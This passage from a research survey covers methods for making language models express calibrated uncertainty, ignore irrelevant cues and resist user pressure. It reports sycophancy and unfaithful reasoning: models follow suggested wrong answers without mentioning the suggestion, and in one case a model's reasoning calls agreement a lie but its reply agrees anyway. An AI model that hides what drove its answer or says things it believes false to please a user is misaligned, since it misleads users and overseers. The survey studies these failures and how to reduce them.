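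*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence score at the end of a response with a warning during the reasoning. The reward for the score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. Training with this reward lowered calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper reports that the share of errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. It also found weak signs of the same distinction between sure and unsure inside the base model, and training seems to have sharpened it. This is some evidence that models have a capacity for calibration that they don't use by default.

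For the warning, the team trained a model to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact. The rewards were as follows:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so it should use the marker when p is below about 57%. Like a reward for abstaining, this teaches the model a single threshold, but the warning comes while there is still time to look something up. In a system that uses the marker to trigger a document search, training raised the share of wrong answers that led to a search from 15.1% to 88.2%.

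Across six factual datasets, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% after training. Much of this gain probably came from better formatting, because the share of responses that ended with an answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among responses with an answer line, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. A program could use the first estimate to help decide which questions need long reasoning.

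### Doubt in ordinary prose

All these methods explicitly ask the model to indicate how sure it is. RLCR's prompt specifies where to put the confidence figure, EPICAR uses a follow-up question, and the instruction for the uncertainty marker tells the model when to write it. Training changes how accurate these indications are, but the experiments don't test whether a model would say "I'm not sure about this" to someone who hadn't asked about its confidence. Three of the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely reasoned about their confidence even when asked, so the team had to force them to.

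Preference training may discourage models from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored different phrasings with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and statements with an expression of doubt −1.86. People relied on the plain statements 86.3% of the time and on the doubtful ones 9.5% of the time, so they heeded the expressions of doubt that training with this reward model would have discouraged. These scores come from one old reward model, and current ones may behave differently.

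Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, come closest to producing calibrated prose. They aim for faithful calibration, in which the confidence a model expresses matches how consistently it gives the same answer over many samples. This differs from matching confidence to accuracy, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer and claims certainty is perfectly faithful.

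Their model writes a confidence score after each sentence. Training rewards faithful scores along with correct answers, ordinary calibration and the right format. The model also has to predict how many of its own scores are faithful, and its accuracy at this gives

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

When a response is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If the model predicts that 90% of its scores are faithful and only 50% are, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction would make it 2. Since even a poor prediction nearly doubles the weight, some of the benefit may come from weighting faithfulness more heavily rather than from the self-assessment. The main comparison is with training that has no multiplier, so it can't separate the two effects.

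Average faithfulness over ten datasets, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Without the multiplier, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen scored 0.51. The team trained each model on only 2,000 trivia questions, so the skill carried over well to other subjects, such as mathematics.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the scored sentences with phrases that express suitable degrees of confidence. Human judges preferred the results by a wide margin to those of an earlier method, which fine-tunes a model to write hedged answers directly. The earlier method does train the habit of hedging into the model's weights, but its phrasing is repetitive, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%.

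The same paper tested three larger commercial models with a prompt designed to draw out faithful expressions of doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee this skill, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.67 with the same kind of prompt while answering only 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

Consistency was also a limited guide to whether these models were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of the questions correctly, and its consistency, used as a measure of confidence, had a Brier score of 0.15 (lower is better), compared with 0.17 for stating 78% confidence every time. For GPT-5, the corresponding scores were 0.19 and 0.21. Stronger models have appeared since, and this test didn't measure whether any of the three would decline a question it couldn't answer.

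## Bias: training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

A model can give a confident answer for a bad reason, such as a suggestion in the prompt. In answer to a multiple-choice question about an oil spill, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose option A. When the prompt suggested option B, the model chose B without mentioning the suggestion, reasoning instead that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall.

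The example comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). Miles Turpin and colleagues had described the pattern, which researchers call biased reasoning, a year earlier. They found that a user's suggestion or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always (A) could steer a chain of thought towards a wrong answer, and that the models rarely mentioned either influence.

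Readers often can't tell from a response's reasoning that it is biased. Chua and colleagues read GPT-3.5's responses to questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and judged 27.2% of them to be biased but coherent, with steps that supported the conclusion. Many of the questions were too hard for them to know the right answer, so a human grader in their position might well have rewarded such a response.

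A model's reasoning also seems to affect its answer. On one reasoning-heavy task, *Talked Out of the Truth* replaced the reasoning a model produced under pressure from a user with reasoning the same model produced without pressure. This corrected most of the answers the model had got wrong by agreeing with the user. A fix that changed only the final answer would therefore leave part of the problem.

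### Why an instruction is a weak remedy

People who give a model a misleading hint seldom know that it is misleading, so they are unlikely to tell the model to disregard it. A company that writes a system prompt can't list every irrelevant detail that might influence an answer.

Some of Chua and colleagues' test prompts included a warning. In one, a user pasted in an argument for a wrong answer and added that they didn't know whether it was correct. GPT-3.5 still chose that answer 67 percentage points more often than it did without the argument. In another, the prompt gave a trivial fact about one of the options and noted that it might be irrelevant, and the model chose that option 14 points more often. These figures don't show how strong the biases would have been without the warnings, but a lot of bias clearly remained with them.

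A general instruction to think critically may do even less. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly models' reasoning reinforces their first opinion. The models' average score was 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.072 with one that encouraged critical thinking, a difference well within the margin of error. This bias differs from following a user's hint, so the result is only indirect evidence here.

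### Training on the answer to the clean question

Chua and colleagues' method, bias-augmented consistency training, uses the model's own behaviour without the cue as the target:

1. Ask the model a question with no cue in the prompt, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to write the recorded response when it sees the question with the cue.

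This resembles context distillation, except that the student sees the extra text and learns to behave as if it weren't there. The training doesn't require knowing the right answer. The team picked the suggested option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested, which would be another bias.

They measured the result with the biased reasoning rate:

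biased reasoning rate = share choosing a given wrong option with the cue − share choosing it without the cue

If a model picks a certain wrong option 12% of the time without a suggestion and 35% of the time when the user suggests it, the biased reasoning rate is the difference, 23 percentage points. Subtracting the 12% matters because a model that knows little will often agree with a wrong suggestion by chance.

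The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples in which a user suggested an answer, mixed with ordinary instruction data. They tested it on new datasets with that cue and with eight other cues it had not seen in training. A control model had the same amount of training on its own answers to prompts without cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
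| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square that marks the right answer in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples in which every bet turned out as the odds favoured | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Trivial fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
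| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues, as reported | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The drop from 23% to 3% is large, but the transfer to other cues is more interesting because developers can't train against cues nobody has thought of. Biases the model wasn't trained against fell by 16 points on average. They also fell by 5 points in the control, so about 11 points came from learning to ignore the suggestion. Coherent biased reasoning on MMLU fell from 27.2% of responses to 15.1%. Accuracy on questions without a biasing cue fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as in the control.

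Varying the wording of the suggestion helped the training reduce biases it didn't target. The main experiment used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and put it in different places in the prompt. With only one wording, the untargeted biases fell by 20% of their original size instead of 37%.

The method failed to train the model to ignore the order of answers. In a test where the model judged which of two responses was better, the share of verdicts that changed when the responses were swapped went from 51% to 49%, no better than the control. Such a question has no clean version, because the responses have to come in some order, and it has no extra text for the model to learn to ignore.

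Training reduced the effect of pasted arguments almost as little, from 67% to 59%. Chua and colleagues suspect that most of the cues work by drawing the model towards a particular option, whereas an argument supplies faulty steps that the model copies. To resist an argument, the model would have to find the flaw, and training it to ignore a bare suggestion gives it no practice at that.

The training also did not make the model more consistent in general. The team wrote ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much the answers varied in bits, where one bit is the variation of a model that splits evenly between two answers. GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 before training and 1.10 after, and the control also scored 1.10. The model had learned to ignore certain kinds of added text, which is narrower than learning to answer a question however it is worded.

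GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and all of this is best read as an early demonstration that the idea can work.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

A year later, a team at Google DeepMind tried the method on newer models and compared it with one that works on the model's internal state. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call the second method activation consistency training. Instead of teaching the model to write the clean response, it adjusts the weights so that the activations on the prompt with the cue come closer to the original model's activations on the clean prompt:

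loss = average over layers and shared tokens of (activation with the cue − original activation without it)²

The shared tokens are the ones after the cue, at the end of the prompt, where the two versions are identical. Training on every position was unstable.

Before training, the team tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on questions that included a wrong suggested answer, and replaced its activations on the prompt with those from the clean version. This raised the share of questions where it avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%.

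That 86% is close to the best possible score. The model answers 61% of clean MMLU questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one about 13% of the time without a suggestion, so a perfectly consistent model would score about 87%. Unlike the biased reasoning rate, this measure doesn't subtract errors the model would make anyway. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem more simply by suggesting only wrong answers that the model hadn't given on the clean question.

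The table shows the share of questions on which each model avoided the wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions. The model in the last column was trained on answers that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues' experiment.

| Model | Before | Matching outputs | Matching activations | GPT-3.5's answers as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.8% / 52.8% |
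| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 70.3% / 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 64.0% / 65.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 73.0% / 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 81.4% / 66.4% |

The two methods worked about equally well on the Gemma models. Both improved resistance to suggestions by roughly 10 to 15 points with little change in accuracy, except that the smallest model lost 2.4 points of accuracy when trained to match activations. Both methods helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, less. Training it to match outputs improved its resistance by 3.2 points and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 1.2, while training it to match activations improved its resistance by almost nothing and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 2.5. After training to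 match outputs, Gemini still chose the suggested wrong answer 10.8% of the time, though its ordinary errors would account for only about 3%.

The last column shows why the model should generate its own training targets. Training Gemini on older answers from GPT-3.5 cut its MMLU accuracy by almost 24 points and made it slightly more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues attribute the damage to imitating a much weaker model. Training the Gemma models on the older answers lowered their accuracy less, but in most cases it also reduced sycophancy less than training on the model's own answers did.

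### Models that reason before answering

Gemini's thinking was turned off, so its results can't show what happens when a model writes a long chain of thought that could lead it to change its answer. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained the reasoning models Qwen3-8B, Nvidia's Nemotron-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with their reasoning on.

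They combined consistency training with the on-policy method that Ye and colleagues used to copy prompts. The student sees the question with a wrong suggestion, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the question without it. Because the student is trained on its own outputs, it practises recovering when its reasoning has begun to lean towards the suggestion.

Averaged over the three models, the share of responses that gave the suggested wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. Bias-augmented consistency training reduced it only to 11.2%. It also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following by 15 to 35 points, compared with at most about 7 for the on-policy version.

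One test question was about how inflation affects saving, and the prompt included a claim that the answer was C, that inflation forces households to save more. After the older training, Qwen3-8B still argued for C, reasoning that people must save more as their money loses value. After on-policy training, it reasoned that inflation makes saving less rewarding and correctly answered D.

The biased reasoning rate, which leaves out errors the model would have made anyway, fell to between 1% and 3%. Most of the wrong answers that still matched the suggestion (the remaining 8.1%) were therefore mistakes that the models also made on the clean question. Consistency training can't correct those, because it trains the model to match its response to the clean question.

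### When the clean answer is wrong

Suppose that, without a hint, a model answers that the coat ends up at the same price, and a user correctly suggests that it ends up cheaper. Consistency training would teach the model to keep answering "the same".

Training a model to ignore suggested answers can reward it for rejecting correct ones, and this happens often enough in practice to matter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 questions that each came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was right in 239 of them. The target response disagreed with the correct suggestion in 144 of those for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

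The team compared four kinds of consistency training: matching outputs, matching activations, matching attention patterns, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for choosing the suggested option as often with the cue as without it. To test whether any of them taught the models when to follow a suggestion, the team took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the rate fell by about as much for right suggestions as for wrong ones. The drop for right suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the four methods.

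Earlier tests had missed this because they used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score. They also kept the cue in the same position as in training. When Gupta and colleagues trained with the suggestion at the start of the prompt and tested with it at the end, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Training with suggestions in several positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, made the output-matching method also work for suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the start.

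A model that favours one answer can seem to resist cues that suggest the others. After the reinforcement learning, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without any cue, and this preference explained much of the method's apparent advantage on Gemma with cues not used in training.

Before training, a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another, had carried the suggestion to the answer. When the team reset those heads in the trained models to their state on the clean prompt, this corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had apparently weakened this route without removing it.

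Both models are small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the results may not fully apply to reasoning models. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, trained towards a similar target, also agreed less with users who were right. They also cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, because the method extends whatever a model does on the clean prompt, good or bad, to other prompts.

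Some hints deserve weight. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(answer given hint) ∝ P(hint if that answer is right) × P(answer before the hint)

Suppose a model gives "cheaper" a probability of 20%, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions suggests that answer. When this user is wrong, they pick each of the two wrong options half the time. The model's probability for "cheaper" should rise to 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 67%. If the user is only guessing, it should stay at 20%. Consistency training teaches the model to keep it at 20% in both cases.

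Gupta and colleagues tried to build this into the training targets. In one variant, they shifted the model's clean answers towards the suggestion, as if it were right 80% of the time. In another, they used the correct answers to fix wrong targets when the suggestion was right. Neither variant taught the models to tell good suggestions from bad. The models rejected fewer right suggestions but also became less resistant to wrong ones, so the effect was mostly that of less training.

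Rewarding correct answers may work better. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment by Qian Wang and others, who used reinforcement learning on prompts in which the cue was right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Those models reportedly kept their performance when the cue was right. But this method needs an answer key, and avoiding that need was one of the main attractions of consistency training.

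### Training on good guesses

A model could learn to give what a user reveals the right weight instead of ignoring it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs on evidence in the prompt. Linlu Qiu and colleagues had tried to improve this by training models on examples of good updating. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models.

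The model's task is to recommend flights to a user with fixed preferences, which it has to infer from the user's choices. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which the user prefers. A separate program does this inference exactly, keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences and updating these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round. It recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

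Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the user actually preferred. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests of Gemma-2 9B, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untrained model stayed near the 33% expected by chance. This measure favours the first copy, which was trained to imitate the program. But the first copy's mistakes were also more sensible, leaning more towards the program's second choice than its third.

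A program's guesses can teach a model more than the true answers can, because the guesses depend only on evidence the model also has. In the first round, nobody can know what the user likes, so the true answer is partly noise to the model. Kim and colleagues' students had a similar problem, since they didn't have the solutions that guided their teachers.

The team also estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its activations and worked out what it would have recommended if it had used them properly. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the copy trained on the program's choices, but from 69% to 78% for the copy trained on true answers. Training on true answers had apparently taught that copy things about the user that it didn't fully use.

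In a test related to consistency training, shuffling the order of the earlier rounds, which shouldn't matter, also made no significant difference to how often either copy agreed with the program. But these results all come from one artificial task with a computable best answer, and Tsvilodub and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. A model that weighs flight choices well may still give in to a user who insists that a coat costs the same.

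### Reasoning that entrenches a first opinion

A model's own initial guess can bias it as much as a user's. Dang and colleagues found that a reasoning model's initial guess affects how long it reflects. Open-ended questions may have no right answer to show whether the reflection helped, so He and colleagues looked for a test that doesn't need one.

Their test relies on a property of rational belief. If someone is 70% sure of a claim and expects to be 80% sure after thinking it over, they should already be 80% sure. Thinking may change their mind, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. The Martingale Score, named after the mathematical term for this property, is the slope M in

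change in belief = M × first belief + constant + error

fitted over many questions. A rational reasoner has a slope of zero. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 90% gains 8 points relative to one that starts at 10%, so the two move apart whatever the evidence. A positive score therefore indicates entrenchment, and a negative one means that beliefs tend to drift back from where they began.

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its reviews. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly each step supported the claim, from 0 to 1. With step-by-step reasoning, the entrenchment score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103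 on opinions, so entrenchment was worst on opinions, where nobody can check the answer.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain the result. If the first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which reduces the score. A more plausible worry is that models word their first statements cautiously and only later express the view they started with, which would look like entrenchment even if the reasoning hadn't changed that view.

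On forecasts, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which would be surprising if distance from zero only reflected a cautious opening. The same relation did not hold up for decisions on papers, perhaps because the conference's own decisions are noisy. Oddly, all three negative scores came from prompts that told the model to stick to its first belief about a paper, even though those prompts should have produced the most entrenchment.

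Only one of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On the ChangeMyView questions with no system prompt, it had the lowest score of the six, 0.050, compared with 0.116 for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. This may mean that trained reasoning entrenches first opinions less than prompted reasoning does, but R1 scored higher than GPT-4o on forecasts, and He and colleagues did not study the question systematically. They suggest that developers could use the score as a training objective, which would need no answer key. A model could lower its score by becoming less predictable without becoming more accurate, so developers would want the Brier score to improve as well.

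## Do trained habits last?

Developers usually test a trained habit soon after training, on short questions that stand alone. In ordinary use, a question may come at the end of a long document or in the middle of an argument, and a company may have since fine-tuned the model for its own work. A model that checks its arithmetic during testing might not do so in these conditions.

### Reasoning in a crowded context

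*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems in four settings: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled as old data, alongside a second, unrelated problem, and as the second turn of a chat, just after the model had solved something else. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and the average number of reasoning tokens per problem.

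| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | One of two problems | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% / 12,364 | 82.1% / 6,939 | 83.6% / 7,279 | 83.8% / 4,722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% / 3,638 | 82.6% / 2,047 | 79.8% / 2,219 | 78.5% / 1,353 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% / 10,762 | 57.6% / 3,711 | 64.0% / 7,466 | 72.5% / 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% / 12,927 | 89.6% / 10,922 | 89.4% / 7,918 | 88.7% / 3,334 |
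| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% / 11,121 | 78.0% / 7,619 | 70.7% / 7,635 | 73.2% / 4,669 |

On this test, every model reasoned less in every setting with added context, but the size of the reduction didn't reliably predict the drop in accuracy. Gemini's reasoning shrank by 74% in the second turn, the largest reduction, yet its accuracy fell by less than a point. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank by 66% after the Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

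On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, the Shakespeare lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 2.5 points (Gemini) to 9.8 points (gpt-oss-120b). The one exception to the shortening was Kimi, whose reasoning in the second turn was slightly longer than usual. When the team ran 30 of these problems 50 times each, most of the lost accuracy was on the medium and hard ones. Checking less apparently did little harm on the easy problems.

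The setting with two problems is harder to interpret. On a programming test, gpt-oss-120b solved 89% of tasks when given one at a time. When it had to write two programs in one response, it solved 51% of the first tasks and 86% of the second. This pattern looks more like trouble producing two programs at once than a lost habit of checking.

Even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant context shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH500 by 18%, and longer passages cut it by about half. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had as large an effect as passages from Shakespeare. With thinking mode off, the model's responses shrank by only 19%, compared with 53% for its reasoning with thinking on.

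### Fewer checks after the same reasoning

The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH500 included only brief remarks about the plays, which dismissed them as irrelevant. Its reasoning was about 12% shorter than usual up to the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it, so most of the lost reasoning was checking.

One possible explanation is that the models reasoned differently from the start and so had less to check. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by deleting the last 64 tokens of nearly finished traces and having the model write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare in front of the problem.

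| Within the 64 new tokens | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ended | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "Wait" appeared | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| "But" appeared | 46% | 38% | 20% |

The model was continuing the same reasoning each time, so the added text must have made it more likely to stop. This result doesn't hold for every model. Gemma 4 31B finished 16.1% of the traces it had written after Shakespeare's plays, whether or not the plays were still there, but an earlier chat turn raised that figure to 32.9%.

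The added text also raised the model's stated confidence. The team asked Qwen3-32B to rate its confidence in unfinished solutions it had written after the Shakespeare. It chose the highest level for 41.2% of the solutions when the plays were removed and 85.4% when 16,000 tokens of the plays were left in. The shift was smaller when the team asked for a number instead, from 82.1% to 90.2%. The team didn't compare these ratings with correctness, so we can't tell in which setting the model was better calibrated. But a program that withholds low-confidence answers would treat the same reasoning differently depending on the text before it.

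### Attempts to restore the checks

A prompt demanding maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b reason longer on the olympiad problems, but the Shakespeare text still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same as with the ordinary prompt. The percentage reductions for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B also hardly changed. After the Shakespeare text, accuracy rose by 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma and fell by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b, but with 400 problems these differences could be due to chance.

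The team also made the models recheck their work by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. With the plays still there, the check raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3%. Removing the plays before the check raised it to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone, so removing them helped Gemma more than the check itself did. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, going from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone.

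To find out when the weakness arises, Rodionov and colleagues tested Olmo 3, whose developers publish models from successive stages of training. On MATH500, the Shakespeare shortened the reasoning model's traces by 29% after supervised fine-tuning, 20% after preference training and 22% in the finished version. The ordinary instruction-tuned version wrote about 26% more after the Shakespeare. The weakness seems to arise when the model learns to reason at length, and later training doesn't remove it.

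The team then tried to train it away by fine-tuning the Olmo reasoning model from the supervised stage on a tenth of its original examples. They added irrelevant text or chat turns before about three quarters of these examples. The table gives accuracy and reasoning tokens on MATH500.

| Text before the problem | Accuracy before this training | Accuracy after it | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
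| None | 94.5% | 96.1% | 2,671 | 2,869 |
| 16,000 tokens of chat | 92.2% | 94.5% | 1,781 | 2,674 |
| 32,000 tokens of chat | 89.1% | 89.8% | 1,611 | 2,606 |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4% | 93.8% | 1,908 | 2,806 |

The model now reasoned at almost its usual length in every setting, but its accuracy still fell by up to 6.3 points. If its only problem had been failing to recognise that a cluttered prompt called for long reasoning, practice with such prompts should have restored its accuracy too. The team leaves open the possibility that long contexts make the reasoning itself less reliable.

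Putting Shakespeare before a mathematics problem is an artificial test, whereas the text that accumulates as an agent works is often partly relevant to its task. Familiar text can also do harm, as when a distilled model receives its old training prompt again. For now, the most practical remedy is probably to give the model a clean prompt for each self-contained problem.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

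Earlier turns of a conversation can also contain the model's own mistakes. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions from standard tests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Models performed about 30% worse than when they received the full instructions at once, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). Even capable models became very unreliable, and once a model had made a mistake, it tended not to recover.

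Suppose a user says that a shop raised the price of a coat by 20% and later cut it, and asks whether the coat is now cheaper than it was originally. The model assumes a 20% cut and says yes. The user then mentions that the cut was 10%, which makes the price 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the original. A careful model would start again, or would have asked about the cut before answering. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to write too much, propose final answers too early, guess missing details wrongly, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

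*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* offers a different explanation. The simulated users are passive and don't correct a model's wrong assumptions, so the model misunderstands what they want but may be no worse at the task. If so, rewriting the user's input to make the intention clear should restore performance, and it did restore much of it.

That result doesn't settle the disagreement, because a clear restatement could also help a model stop relying on its earlier answers. Neither account explains Rodionov and colleagues' second-turn results, where the problem was complete and the earlier turn was unrelated. Still, a user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong can apply the remedy by starting a new chat with everything in one message.

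### Repeated disagreement

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore a suggestion in its prompt, but a real user may repeat the suggestion, find new arguments or get upset. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never concedes. They used 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype. After each reply, the simulated user chose from 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion or plain contradiction, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. A conversation lasted up to 25 turns and ended early if the tested model collapsed, meaning it asserted the false claim as a general truth.

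| Model | False facts: wrong from the start | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |
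| Olmo 3 7B Think | 37% | 57% | 88% | 25% | 62% |

The collapse rates include questions that a model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own scores, but a human agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

These numbers don't necessarily mean that repeated challenges make a model more likely to give in, because each turn is also another chance to do so. GPT-5.6 Terra started with the right position on 98 of the false-fact questions and abandoned 23 of them in the first four challenges. If each later group of four challenges had overturned the same share of the remaining positions, it would have abandoned about 80% by the end, but it abandoned 64%. Repeated pressure may still have had some cumulative effect, because the positions that survived the early challenges were probably the ones the model held most firmly. Gemini 3.1 Pro does seem to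 have become more likely to give in, since it held its position on 49 questions through turn 5, then gave in on 42 of those by turn 10.

Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because safety training penalises endorsing them, whereas no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. That is plausible, although the models may also have been less sure of the facts to begin with. Training in long reasoning didn't help Olmo 3. Its reasoning version did about as badly as the ordinary one on false facts and worse on stereotypes. (The Olmo models could see only the ten most recent turns, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.)

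Reasoning may not help much if the model already has the correct answer. In the four models whose reasoning was available, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the kind of question. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was talking with a user who believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. It still disagreed at turn 9 but agreed at turn 12, although its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction. The reply left that correction out. Tang and colleagues interpret such cases as a choice to please the user. Whether or not "choice" is the right word, the failure often occurs between the reasoning and the reply, where more checking would help little.

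Models weakened their position more often after emotional appeals (44.3%) than after appeals to logic (20.0%). DeepSeek gave in on 50% of the false-fact questions within five turns when the simulated user adapted to its replies, compared with 20% when the user followed an older test's fixed scripts. A developer who tests with scripts could easily overestimate how well a habit withstands pressure.

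SPINE doesn't compare models before and after training against sycophancy, so it can't show how much trained resistance lasts. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) comes closer, using GRPO to train five models to resist pressure and then trying them on a separate sycophancy test. The influence of an answer suggested in advance fell by 15 to 17 points, but giving in to a follow-up challenge fell by only 0 to 4 points. Chua and colleagues saw a larger improvement when a user asked GPT-3.5 "Are you sure?" Resistance to a first suggestion therefore sometimes extends to later challenges, but developers can't count on it.

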